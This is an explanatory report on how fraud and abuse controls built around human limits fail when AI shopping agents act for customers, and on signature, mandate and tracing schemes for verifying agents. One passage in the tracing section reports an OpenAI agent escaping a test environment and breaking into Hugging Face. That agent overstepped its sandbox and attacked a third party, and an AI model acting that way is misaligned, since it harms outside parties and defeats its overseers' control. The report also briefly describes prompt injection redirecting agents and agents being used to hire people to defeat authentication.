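# Fraud, Rate and Abuse Controls That Assume a Human User

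## What the controls do and which human limits they rely on

Banks, shops and online platforms use automatic controls to keep out fraud and abuse. Some test whether a visitor is human. Others count how often a card or account appears, compare a purchase with the customer's earlier ones, or hold a payment until somebody confirms it. Their designers assumed that customers type with two hands, forget passwords, get bored and usually want one thing at a time. Some customers now use an agent, which is software built on an AI model that follows a person's instruction by carrying out steps such as browsing, logging in or paying. An agent lacks most of these human limits, so a control that relies on them may stop working or may act against the wrong party.

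Suppose a shopper asks an agent to restock the kitchen. The agent adds twenty items to the basket within seconds and goes to pay. The shop's software detects clicks faster than a person could make, coming from a data-centre computer this customer has never used, and refuses the order as the work of a bot (a program that sends requests to a site automatically). The customer and the card are both legitimate. The software measured the clicks and identified the computer correctly, but its rule wrongly treats speed and an unfamiliar computer as signs of a thief.

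That example is invented, and the recorded cases are less clear-cut. Time Under Tension, an AI consultancy that stands to gain if retailers prepare for agents, tested three browser agents at 11 large Australian retailers. Nearly half of the test runs met some check for a human, according to Mediaweek's *Retailers risk losing customers as AI shopping agents arrive*. Meeting a check doesn't necessarily mean being refused, and the published results don't show that speed triggered the checks. At JB Hi-Fi, where the agents did best, they finished tasks in a little under 2.2 minutes, which plenty of people could match.

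Other refusals are deliberate policy. In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, a reporter who had read of a blanket ban asked OpenAI's agent to buy dental chews, and the agent could do nothing on the site. The Verge reported that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab had confirmed blocking agents from customers' accounts over security concerns (reproduced in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents*, 2026). *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) distinguishes such deliberate blocks from cases in which a site mistakes an agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk. Only the mistaken refusals reveal anything about the assumptions built into a control, and the customer may have no way of knowing which kind has occurred.

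### The controls

A site may require visitors to pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, before it shows them a page. The classic form was reading distorted letters. A rate limit caps how many requests one account, address or device may make in a set time. An account lockout locks the account after a certain number of wrong passwords. A security question asks for a fact that the owner should know and a stranger should not, such as the name of a first school.

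Sites also check which device someone is using and how they use it. A device fingerprint is a set of technical traits, such as the operating system, browser settings and cookies from earlier visits, that a site uses to recognise a device or browser. Transmit Security's *Blinded by the Agent* (2025), a report from a company that sells fraud detection, says that when the fingerprint is new, the bank usually treats the login as riskier and asks for a one-time code or the answer to a security question. Behavioural biometrics are measures of how someone types, scrolls and moves a mouse, used to recognise a person or detect a program. If a password that a customer normally types haltingly is pasted in one day, and the cursor moves in perfectly steady lines, the bank may suspect a bot or a customer acting under a fraudster's pressure.

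Several more controls apply at the payment stage. A velocity check flags too many events, such as card attempts, from one source within a set time. Unlike a rate limit, which rejects whatever exceeds a cap, often to protect the servers, a velocity check looks for a pattern typical of fraud. Using one card at dozens of merchants within minutes would trigger it, and the bank might then decline some of the payments or alert its staff. A fraud score estimates how likely a transaction or session is to be fraudulent, and the shop holds or rejects orders that score above a threshold.

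A purchase cap limits how much one customer may buy, in items or in money. An approval step requires a person to confirm an action before it goes ahead. Walmart included both in the tools for agents that it announced in October 2026. Customers will be able to require approval for every purchase or let an agent buy alone up to a spending limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Customers set this cap to restrain their agents, whereas shops traditionally set caps to restrain customers.

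### Four human limits

A human limit is a fact about people that a control relies on. Four of them account for most of what these controls do.

The controls rely on four human limits: speed, memory, fatigue and coherent intention. People read, click and type slowly and unevenly. They can keep track of only a few passwords, accounts and invented identities, and they know their own past better than strangers do. Dull work tires them, so hardly anyone fills in the same form a hundred times. Over an hour or a day, a person usually pursues one goal, so their clicks and payments are consistent with each other and look much like last month's.

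The fraud specialist Transmit Security writes of transaction monitoring that "the common thread is an assumption of human limitations". It gives the example of a shopper, who could not realistically place dozens of orders across many sites in one minute.

| Control | Human limit it relies on | Harm it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAPTCHA | Speed and fatigue: each test costs a person time and attention | Mass sign-ups, rigged polls, automated password guessing |
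| Rate limit | Speed and fatigue: one person sends few requests, then stops | Overloaded servers, bulk copying |
| Account lockout | Memory: a forgetful owner needs a few tries, a guesser needs very many | Password guessing |
| Security question | Memory: the owner recalls a private fact that strangers do not know | Account takeover |
| Device fingerprint | Fatigue: people keep to one or two devices because changing is a nuisance | Takeover from an unfamiliar machine, many accounts behind one machine |
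| Behavioural biometrics | Speed: hands are slow and uneven, each pair in its own way | Account takeover, automated sessions |
| Velocity check | Speed: one person makes only so many payments in an hour | Trying out stolen card numbers, rapid spending on one card |
| Fraud score | Coherent intention: a customer's purchases fit together | Purchases with stolen cards or accounts |
| Purchase cap | Memory and fatigue: keeping up many accounts is a burden | Hoarding and resale |
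| Approval step | Coherent intention: whoever confirms knows what they set out to do | Payments the customer never wanted |

Of these controls, the device fingerprint matches a human limit least closely, because it depends as much on the price of computers as on people's patience. Fatigue weakens the approval step rather than supporting it, because a person who must confirm too many things stops reading them.

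A CAPTCHA tests an ability, but it protects a site by admitting only people, who are slow and get bored. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, a study of how sites might recognise agents, Xu and Li (2026) argue that everything a human does on a site takes time and attention, while a script can repeat its requests using few resources. Once a program completes the test, the site can no longer rely on those human limits.

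The controls also differ in how much protection they would lose if the human limit no longer held. A lockout after five wrong passwords stops the sixth guess whether it comes from a person or a machine, and a cap of four tickets per account restricts any buyer who has one account. Designers rely on human limits when they choose these numbers. They allow five tries because owners forget their passwords, and four tickets per account because few people will run dozens of accounts. Behavioural biometrics would lose more because they measure the human limit itself, which they can't do if the customer is no longer using the keyboard.

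### Stated and silent assumptions

Controls that depend on facts about people are older than computers. Under dual control, banks require two employees to act together to open a vault or send a large payment, on the assumption that two people are less likely to agree on a dishonest plan than one person is to form one alone.

The inventors of tests for humans stated their assumption openly. *Mandatory human participation* (Xu, Lipton and colleagues, 2003) proposed a scheme to check whether a visitor is human, whereas ordinary authentication checks the visitor's identity. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) gave the fullest statement of the assumption. One motive for that work was a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, in which students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with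 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Another motive was free email, where programs were signing up for thousands of accounts every minute.

Under their definition, a test is a CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability above β, and if any program that passes with a probability above η would amount to a solution of some artificial intelligence problem that researchers agree is hard. They point out that nobody can prove that no program will ever pass, since from a mechanistic point of view the human brain is itself a program that does, so "hard" can only mean that the people working on the problem think it is hard.

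The test then depends on the gap between β and η. A site can widen the gap by repeating the test. For example, a program that succeeds one time in ten will pass two rounds in a row only one time in a hundred. But the number of rounds the site needs can grow in proportion to 1/(β − η)². If the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1, the site may need up to 64 times as many rounds, and real customers would leave long before the end. If there is no gap, repeating the test doesn't help. Von Ahn and colleagues wrote that many researchers expected programs to solve all such problems eventually, and they proposed switching to new problems whenever a program learned to solve the old ones. By 2025 Transmit Security was warning that AI vision models could solve CAPTCHAs.

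The CAPTCHA was published with a statement of when it would stop working. Most controls come with no such statement, and some protections were never designed as controls. For example, a company may not limit how many complaints a customer can send. The queue stays manageable because writing a complaint is tedious, so people do it only when they are annoyed enough. The staff who answer the complaints may never have thought of this tedium as protection, but they would notice its loss if customers had agents to do the writing.

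In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Harry Surden described this kind of protection well before agents existed. He observed that physical and technological barriers regulate conduct as laws do, by making it more difficult or expensive. Some barriers are explicit, such as a fence, which somebody built for the purpose. Others are latent and come from the effort or expense of doing something with the technology of the day. His main example is paper court files, which were public and contained social security numbers and financial details. Finding anything in them meant going to the records office, making repeated requests to a clerk and searching through thousands of pages, so hardly anyone did it on a large scale. Society could rely on that difficulty instead of a law. Courts removed this protection when they put searchable records on the web.

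Surden then draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined one person's right as other people's duty to refrain from something. If difficulty or expense reliably makes others refrain, Surden reasons, the effect is like having a right, even though no statute mentions it. A technology that removes the obstacle then has the same effect as repealing a law, but without a decision by any legislature. The change also tends to be abrupt. Legal deterrence rises and falls with the chance of punishment, whereas a prohibitive obstacle stops nearly everyone until it is removed, and then stops nobody. Policymakers tend to notice late because they have little reason to ask why unwanted conduct is rare until it becomes common.

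Surden was writing about privacy, but the argument extends easily from court files to fraud controls and complaints queues. Surden concedes that practical obstacles are blunt and stop harmless or useful conduct along with the rest, so the old ones don't necessarily deserve restoring. The tedium of complaining kept the queue short, but it also deterred people with good complaints. The essay advises first asking which conduct society wants to prevent, then writing a rule that targets that conduct more precisely than the accidental obstacles did.

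### How the controls fail with agents

When agents become clients, a control can fail by refusing legitimate ones or by admitting abuse that it used to stop.

The first failure has a precedent in the financial apps that, before AI agents, logged in to customers' bank accounts to collect data. According to Transmit Security, banks often treated these logins as an attack because a single server was accessing many accounts. The company expects agents to have the same problem. An agent that runs on a cloud computer looks like a new device at every login, may share an address with dozens of other customers' agents, and types in a way that matches nobody's profile. In payments, the result would be a false decline, in which a bank or shop refuses a legitimate transaction because it looks like fraud. These scenarios are hypothetical and come from a company with something to sell, but the design of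 a real product supports them. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Agent to hand control back to the user at CAPTCHAs and logins, so the customer still has to do part of the task. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) describes a more irritating version, in which the site ejects the agent at the last moment.

The second failure, wrongly admitting a fraudster, is harder to notice because the fraudster will not complain as a wrongly refused customer would. It can happen because programs have learned to pass a test, or because an inconvenience that once kept abuse rare no longer does. Thoma (2026) argues in *Agentic Commerce* that agents do not experience friction as people do, so they can retry payments and make very small transactions at machine speed. Thoma works for AtData, which sells identity data to fraud teams, and gives no counts of this activity. Transmit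 Security projects that fraud losses will rise by up to 500% in the coming years, but it also sells a remedy.

A single control, such as behavioural biometrics, may both lock out a customer's agent for typing too evenly and miss a fraudster's program that does not stand out. Adjusting the threshold only trades one error for the other. Transmit Security says banks can either relax the behavioural rules when they suspect an agent is acting, or treat every absence of human behaviour as high risk and demand further proof. A threshold works well when honest and dishonest sessions score differently, but it cannot separate a customer's agent from a thief's agent if both get the same score.

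### Scripts, customers' agents and fraudsters' agents

The word "bot" covers programs that a shop would want to treat quite differently. An ordinary script follows fixed steps and involves no AI model. Most of these controls were designed to stop scripts, which are recognizable by their speed. Xu and Li compared scripts, agents and twelve human participants on three tasks, such as buying a USB drive, in a test copy of an online shop. The median visit, from the first request to the last, took 4.4 seconds for scripts, 39.4 seconds for people and 43.6 seconds for agents. Agents also paused longer between requests than people did, with a median gap of 3.2 seconds against 0.6.

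The imaginary agent that filled a basket in seconds was therefore behaving like a script, and real agents may be slower than their owners. Twelve people from one institute are too small a sample to settle the matter. Xu and Li call timing an unreliable sign because it is easy to change. They also measured only single visits, so their results don't show what happens when one customer uses many agents. Even so, a rule that treats only fast visitors as automated would have missed every typical agent in their test.

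Even a perfect detector of agents could not tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's, because the same software can serve both. Thoma writes that legitimate and malicious agents "often operate with similar speed and coordination", and concludes that automation is no longer a clear signal of risk. That conclusion is hard to fault, though it suits a company that sells other signals. Xu and Li accept that a malicious agent would pass their own test for agents, just as a malicious human can pass a CAPTCHA.

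*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that each site publish a file stating what agents may do there. It distinguishes compliant agents, which are open to following a site's policies while they act for a user, from rule-breaking ones. This distinction is useful to a site's owner, but it doesn't separate honest agents from fraudulent ones. Amazon bars outside agents and Walmart has invited them in, according to Jamaica Observer's *Walmart welcomes AI shopping agents* (2026), so an agent doing the same honest errand for the same customer follows the rules at Walmart and breaks them at Amazon. A fraudster's agent with a stolen card might obey every posted rule. Prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it, can also make an agent start following someone else's instructions partway through a task.

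The customer's agent and the fraudster's agent differ in who instructed them and whether that person had the right to do so. Of the ten controls in the table, only the approval step comes close to checking this.

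## The case for verifying the agent and who authorised it

If a bank can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's by watching it, the bank could instead check the authority behind the agent. It would ask which agent is calling, which customer it acts for and what that customer has allowed. Six banks that published joint principles in September 2026 favour this approach. So do Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare, a company that screens and delivers traffic for other companies' websites. Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare also have products to sell for it.

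According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), a site could assume that a human visitor was one individual who moved at human speed, read for personal use and was accountable to society and the law. A site cannot count on any of this with an agent. The agent may be one of thousands under a single owner, and the site may not know who is accountable for it.

On this view, a bank wants to know whether the account's owner ordered the payment. It relied on indirect evidence, such as typing rhythm and familiar devices, because it had no convenient way to check the order itself. Agents weaken that evidence, but they also make direct proof practical, because software can sign every request it sends with little computation, while a shopper wouldn't tolerate signing forty requests to buy one pair of shoes.

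An opinion piece in American Banker makes the stronger claim that an agent has no meaningful network address, device fingerprint or behavioural biometrics, which is an overstatement. An agent that runs in the customer's own browser uses the customer's device and address, and the agents that Xu and Li timed were about as slow as people. The piece is more convincing when it argues that missing signs of identity hurt card-issuing banks most, because these banks approve the payments and bear liability for fraud. It also cites Visa's finding that malicious transactions by bots rose 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. However, Visa sells protection against such attacks, and a count of attacks doesn't show which controls failed.

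Verification can supplement the fraud score. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that payment firms include the customer's original instruction, the agent's identity token and its past transactions in their fraud checks. Payment firms may then find that a burst of activity that looks alarming on its own came from an authenticated agent doing what its owner asked.

### What the six banks asked for

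The six banks are NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, New Zealand's ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), they found that customers were enthusiastic about agents but feared that one might buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to a scam. The banks warned of agents that ask for card details and enter them directly into websites, or that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

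They plan to discuss several proposals with policymakers, including a duty to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customer data. They also want competing systems to work together. The proposal closest to verification, in PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), is that each transaction should carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment.

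A record of the customer's instruction to the agent would help with disputes that a login record can't settle. A login record shows only that somebody entered the right password. With the instruction, the bank could compare what the agent bought with what the customer had asked it to buy.

Banks have commercial reasons to want a say in these rules. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco warned that customers may open an AI agent instead of their bank's app, weakening their relationship with the bank. The principles also came late. Other payment companies were already pressing ahead with the technology, as Pizzolato (2026) points out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*

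### How a site checks a signed request

A signed agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, and a site can check that signature against a registered key. The main method is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare engineers proposed in 2025. It applies an existing internet standard for signing web requests.

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website. It may also register the key with a security provider such as Cloudflare.
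2. Each time the agent sends a request, the company's software uses the private key to compute a signature over a few details, including the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires. The signature travels with the request.
3. The site, or a security provider working for it, looks up the public key and tests the signature. The test fails if someone changed a signed detail, used a different private key or sent the request too late.
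4. The site applies its own policy. It may admit the agent, limit its rate, let it see products but not the checkout, or turn it away.

Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it, so a shop can recognise the agent without being able to impersonate it. Bandara and colleagues propose that agents state their identity, the person they represent and their intent in each request, much as browsers state their name and version. But any program can send such a statement, so a site would need a signature or some other proof before relying on it.

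Small shops need not each do the checking themselves, because a few companies handle traffic for very many sites. Cloudflare alone carries over 16% of global internet traffic, according to Bandara and colleagues.

A site can refuse an agent even if its signature is valid. OpenAI signs ChatGPT Agent's requests, but Amazon still bars outside agents. Signing also makes a refusal easier to enforce, because the site no longer has to guess which visitors are agents. A company whose agents are unwelcome on many sites therefore has a reason not to sign.

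A Web Bot Auth signature shows which company's agent is calling, but not which customer it is working for or what limits apply to it. OpenAI's key is the same whether ChatGPT Agent is working for a loyal customer or for someone who signed up that morning with a stolen card.

### How a payment mandate works

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and published in October 2025, also lets an agent identify its customer. It uses the same kind of signature, but Visa first vets the agent and registers its key. When the agent visits a shop, its signature covers the specific site and page and shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The signature expires within minutes and includes a number that the shop should accept only once. The agent can also send payment information and details that let the shop recognise an existing customer. The shop then knows whose order it is handling,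 but it may still not know what the customer allowed.

A mandate supplies that last part. It is a verifiable record of what a customer authorised an agent to do, with limits such as price or expiry. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open design intended to let any compliant agent buy from any compliant shop. The version that Google published in September 2025 has three kinds of mandate:

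- An intent mandate records what the customer wants and on what conditions. The customer signs it in advance, so that the agent can buy later without asking again.
- A cart mandate records the exact goods and price. The shop signs it as a promise to sell on those terms, and a customer who is present signs it too.
- A payment mandate informs the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the customer was present.

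Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy one pair of running shoes for under $100 by Friday. The agent writes an intent mandate listing the type of goods, quantity, price limit and expiry date, and shows it to the customer. The customer corrects any misunderstanding and signs the mandate on a phone.

On Thursday the agent finds a pair for $89, with $7 for delivery. It presents the mandate to the shop, which checks the customer's signature and the conditions, then signs a cart for $96. The agent sends the payment mandate through the card network to the bank. The bank can see that an agent is buying for an absent customer and can approve the payment, decline it or ask the customer to confirm. The shop can also ask the customer to confirm before selling if it doubts that its shoes meet the description.

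Other outcomes show how much depends on what the mandate contains and who checks it.

| What the agent tries to buy | What the mandate settles |
| --- | --- |
| Shoes for $80 on Saturday | The mandate has expired, so the shop should refuse |
| Shoes for $96 plus $9 delivery | Nothing, unless the mandate states whether the limit includes delivery |
| A second pair for $60 on Thursday | The price and date are fine, so someone must have kept a record of the first sale |
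| Running shoes two sizes too small for $70 | The purchase is valid unless the mandate states a size |
| A $90 gift card | The goods don't match, but a check of the price alone would miss this |

A computer can check a price or a date exactly against a limit, but not a request for "comfortable shoes for a beginner", which an agent may interpret differently from one day to the next. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, raises the related problem that payment law assumes determinate instructions, whereas AI systems may not behave the same way twice. Mandates reduce the difficulty, without removing it, by putting as much as possible into fields that a computer can check. They also don't settle who pays when an agent stays within every limit and still buys the wrong shoes.

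Purchases that happen later are also the hard case for the card industry. EMVCo (2026), the body that maintains the technical standards for payment cards, released a draft framework for payments by agents on 1 September. It concentrates on cases where the customer's intent has to be managed over time. The mandate matters less when the customer is there to approve the final choice. In a purchase that ING describes, a customer gave an AI assistant their dates, their budget and the kind of concert they wanted from Amsterdam's Royal Concertgebouw Orchestra, then picked one of the assistant's suggestions and approved the payment.

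### What a valid signature doesn't show

A signature shows that someone with the private key sent the request, but not what that person intends. A fraudster can open an account with a reputable agent company, and the company's software will sign the fraudster's requests just as it signs any other customer's.

A mandate has a similar weakness. If a thief controls the customer's account and can sign for the customer, the mandate will record what the thief wants. Mandates depend on the bank or wallet having linked the signing key to the right person at the start. To make that link, the bank may use a password, a one-time code or a device check, which are the older controls whose weaknesses made mandates attractive.

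Supporters can answer that one careful check is better than many poor ones. A bank can examine a passport or ask for a fingerprint when a customer sets up a key, but not at every click. This seems right, but relying on one check makes each mistake at enrolment more serious, because a thief who gets through has valid proof of authority for everything they do afterwards.

Prompt injection is a separate problem, because an honest customer's agent will still send requests with a genuine signature after an attacker has redirected it. Mandates improve on signatures alone by limiting the loss. An agent authorised to buy one pair of shoes for under $100 can lose the customer up to $100 if the bank enforces the limit, while an agent that holds the card number could lose far more. Mastercard makes a broader version of this argument in its research, expecting trust to come from clear mandates, narrow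 permissions, audit trails and ways to reverse a purchase. Those protections would limit the damage even when nobody detects the bad intention.

### Agents that don't identify themselves

Verification is voluntary on most sites, and few agents identify themselves today. A rule that agents must disclose what they are will mainly affect honest ones. A dishonest agent can ignore the rule, and the site then still has to judge it by its behaviour.

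The usual reply is that a missing signature will become suspicious once honest agents sign, but this depends on how many do. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 visits from agents, of which 50 are fraudulent and unsigned. If 20% of the honest agents sign, the unsigned group contains 760 honest visits and 50 fraudulent ones, so about 6% of it is fraud, barely more than the 5% across all visits. If 90% sign, only 95 honest visits remain unsigned, and the share of fraud rises to 34%. A missing signature is therefore quite informative at high adoption but nearly useless at low adoption, so early adopters have little to gain.

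Email went through a similar change. Under a standard called DKIM, which dates from 2007, the organisation that sends a message signs it and the receiver looks up the public key. This gave receivers a dependable name to which they could attach a reputation, though it did not stop spam, since spammers can sign their own messages. Google and Yahoo did not begin to require authentication from bulk senders until February 2024, about seventeen years later. Google has since reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users. That figure measures compliance rather than the amount of spam, but it shows that a few large receivers can get most senders to sign.

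The comparison helps the case for verification, with two reservations. A large mail provider's signature covers its honest and dishonest users alike, so receivers depend on the provider to police its accounts. A shop that accepts signed agents would depend on OpenAI or Google in the same way. More seriously, practically all mail passes through a server that can sign it, while a person using an ordinary browser has no key to sign with. The shop in the example above would first have to separate the unsigned agents from the many people who also arrive unsigned. If it treated every unsigned visitor harshly, it would also penalise customers who shop for themselves.

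### Tying the agent to a verified person

One way round this is to let people also prove that they are real and distinct, without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential for this purpose. An issuer, such as a government, checks each applicant and gives nobody more than one credential. When the holder visits a site, the site learns that the credential is valid and receives a pseudonym that works only there. The site can recognise the holder next time, but neither it nor the issuer can track the holder across sites.

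The paper suggests that people could also use such credentials to vouch for their agents. A ticket seller could then apply its limit of four tickets to each person, however many agents that person runs. This would restore a limit that software can otherwise evade easily by creating more accounts.

AgentKit, which World and Coinbase launched in 2026, is a commercial version of the idea. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes it as an identity layer for "human-backed agents". World scans people's irises to verify that they are distinct, and Coinbase runs a cryptocurrency exchange. Both companies would benefit if sites came to expect proof that an agent has a person behind it. Customers who have never had an iris scan would gain nothing from AgentKit, and many people may not want one.

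A verified person can still work for somebody else. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 paid tasks on RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people, and found that software had posted about a third of them. Some tasks involved impersonation or helping to defeat authentication, and the median payment for the abusive tasks was $25 per worker. The study counted offers on one site, so it doesn't show how many tasks people completed or how common the practice is elsewhere.

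Even so, the $25 figure helps in judging what personhood credentials could achieve. If borrowing a verified person's credential cost about that much, nobody would do it to post one spam comment worth a fraction of a cent, but somebody might well do it to get a fraudulent loan of several thousand dollars. The credential would therefore deter abuse that depends on huge numbers of cheap accounts, but do much less against abuse in which each account is valuable.

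### Tracing an agent to its owner afterwards

Sites could also let unidentified agents in and look for the owner only when something goes wrong. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. The owner is hard to trace because the victim sees what the agent did but not whose account was behind it. The company that runs the AI model has the account in its logs but doesn't know about the harm. Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face had detected the attack and OpenAI had noticed something odd in its own evaluation, but nothing in the attack traffic identified OpenAI as the source. The connection emerged only when the companies brought their investigations together.

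Their method traces an agent to the account behind it. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it. The simplest example is an unusual reference code in a customer support reply. The body then asks the model company to search its logs for that content within a narrow period. A match identifies the session and the account that paid for it, and the company can then warn the owner, suspend the account or preserve evidence for a court.

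In experiments by Chocron and colleagues, such codes identified the right session almost every time when the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide. For owners who are, the researchers use the meaning of the content rather than its exact words, and they report that this method also held up against deliberate evasion. This approach is attractive because honest agents don't have to register anywhere or reveal their owners as they browse.

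Tracing has limits that matter for fraud. It doesn't reach agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. It requires the model company to keep logs, search them honestly and reject improper requests, since the same search could expose a customer who has done nothing wrong. It identifies only an account, which a fraudster may have opened under a false name. And because it begins after someone has noticed the harm, it can't help a bank decide whether to approve a pending payment. Tracing might make owners more careful, but it would supplement a mandate rather than replace it.

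### How far adoption has gone

By late 2026 there were many schemes. American Express (2025) announced that it was working with Cloudflare to use Web Bot Auth and contributing to Google's protocol. According to The Payments Association's timeline, it launched its own agent programme in April 2026, which included the first protection from a card network for agent purchases. In the same month the Chinese card network UnionPay launched an open protocol, after a pilot in Hong Kong. Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risks of agents, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026).

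The schemes don't yet work together. GFTN, which organises financial technology events, counted at least half a dozen competing protocols for identity, authorisation and payment, and said the platforms processing agents' transactions had not settled on any of them. A shop might therefore have to check several kinds of proof, and a customer might have a mandate that one shop accepts but another can't read.

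Two efforts aim to reduce the fragmentation. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International have proposed common principles for registering and identifying agents. As Electronic Payments International reports, each company would still run its own verification and make its own decisions, so one company might accept an agent that another rejects. Visa and Mastercard are also among the 26 founding members of an industry alliance that includes the payments processor Fiserv and the fraud-prevention company Sardine, according to American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*.

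Actual use is harder to measure, and much of what companies have announced is demonstrations. Mastercard describes a live purchase by an agent, made with ING and the payments processor Worldline, as a step from isolated pilots towards something repeatable. Payments Dive, reporting on a conference panel with American Express executives, wrote that few consumers were completing purchases through agents. It also cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that such purchases could reach $190 billion to $385 billion in the United States by 2030. The British retailer John Lewis said in September that searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, Reuters reported. Those figures cover searches rather than sales, and they don't show how many of the agents could prove whom they were working for.

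With so few purchases, nobody has yet shown that verified agents produce less fraud than unverified ones. The mandates have been tested in demonstrations and pilots, but not by years of attack from people who profit from defeating them. No equivalent yet exists of the bulk-mail rule that Google and Yahoo imposed. The Bank Underground post asks whether a central body should mandate identity for agents, as regulators already set principles for how banks identify their customers. *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the Emerging Payments Association Asia started a 12-month programme in November to recommend how paying agents should operate in six countries, including India, Japan and Australia.

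## The case for judging behaviour, whoever is acting

Most agents still arrive without proof of who sent them, so sites must decide how to handle them without it. Arkose Labs and hCaptcha, which sell bot management software that detects automated visitors and decides how to treat them, argue that sites should judge visitors by what they are trying to do. In *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026), the Arkose researcher Mitchell Davies says, "Every agent we track shows signs of automation somewhere," and adds that whether agents show such signs was never the question.

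On this view, banks and shops looked for programs mainly because fraudsters used them and customers didn't. They feared stolen accounts and fake orders, and checking whether a user was human was easier than detecting fraud directly and usually gave the right answer. The check was never perfect, because people will solve CAPTCHAs for fraudsters who pay enough, according to teaching notes from Rutgers University. Now that customers use programs too, the check is wrong more often.

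A site also cannot avoid agents by declining to build anything for them. In *Population Two Arrives*, Arkose's chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, describes asking Muse to book a United Airlines flight. Muse is a personal agent that Meta released in the United States in September 2026. It had no direct connection to the airline, so it opened the ordinary website, logged in to Gosschalk's account and booked the flight. If the site had blocked Muse, United would have lost a sale, and the customer might have known only that the site didn't work.

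The most persuasive example for this view comes from Cequence, another seller of such software. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent over one week in October. Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced errors, because the visitors were attackers trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. A signature check could have exposed the false name, but only if the real agent signs its requests. The run of failed logins exposed the abuse whether a person or a program was behind it. At a telecom carrier, by contrast, Cequence scored more than 270,000 transactions as automated but harmless, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

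### Three categories of agent

Arkose Labs' *Arkose Agent Trust Manager Helps Companies Accelerate Revenue* (2026), a product announcement from June, divides agents into three categories:

- Self-disclosing good agents identify themselves, for example by signing their requests or publishing the network addresses they use.
- Non-disclosing good agents act for real customers but don't identify themselves. Arkose's examples now include Muse and Instinct, an invitation-only agent from a San Francisco company called Spear Street Technology.
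- Malicious agents take over accounts, create fake ones or commit payment fraud, usually while posing as ordinary browsers.

Gosschalk expects agents to move between the first two categories. Meta is considering taking a share of the purchases that Muse starts, so it would gain if shops recognised Muse at the checkout. It has no such reason to identify Muse at a login page, where the site would probably refuse it. Gosschalk therefore applies the categories to a visit to a particular page, not to a whole product.

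A site can check whether an agent belongs in the first category. The other two differ in purpose, and Gosschalk accepts that they look the same on the surface. "Good" is therefore Arkose's judgement about a visit, and another company might disagree. hCaptcha (2026) wrote in February that legitimate agents should clearly identify themselves, and it accused some agent companies of evading detection just as criminals do. The two sellers agree that behaviour matters but disagree about whether hiding is itself bad behaviour.

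### Arkose's figures for July to September 2026

Arkose's first *State of Agentic AI Trust Report* covers logins, registrations, checkouts, password resets and one-time passcodes on the sites of its customers, which include Meta, the maker of Muse. According to Hinton's *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (2026), the report gives shares and multiples rather than counts, so outsiders can't tell how many sessions each percentage is based on.

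| What Arkose measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Protected sessions that came from a named agent | About 1 in 5,200 |
| Arkose customers that had seen agents on protected pages by 30 September | 65.2% |
| Agent sessions classed as legitimate | 77.4% |
| Known bot sessions classed as legitimate | 7.9% |
| Legitimate agent sessions without verified identity | 97.7% |
| ChatGPT agent sessions that carried a signature | 78.4% |
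| Instinct sessions rated medium or high risk | 96.8%, none linked to an attack |
| Muse sessions rated medium or high risk | 24.9%, none linked to an attack |

Agents had reached most of these businesses, but in small numbers. At a rate of one in 5,200, a site with a million protected sessions a month would see about 190 from named agents. Muse's sessions were up more than thirtyfold in September. Signatures were rare because ChatGPT's agent, the only one that signs at scale, made up little of the agent traffic. If it signed about 78% of its legitimate sessions and only 2.3% of all legitimate agent sessions carried a signature, it accounted for at most about 3% of legitimate agent sessions.

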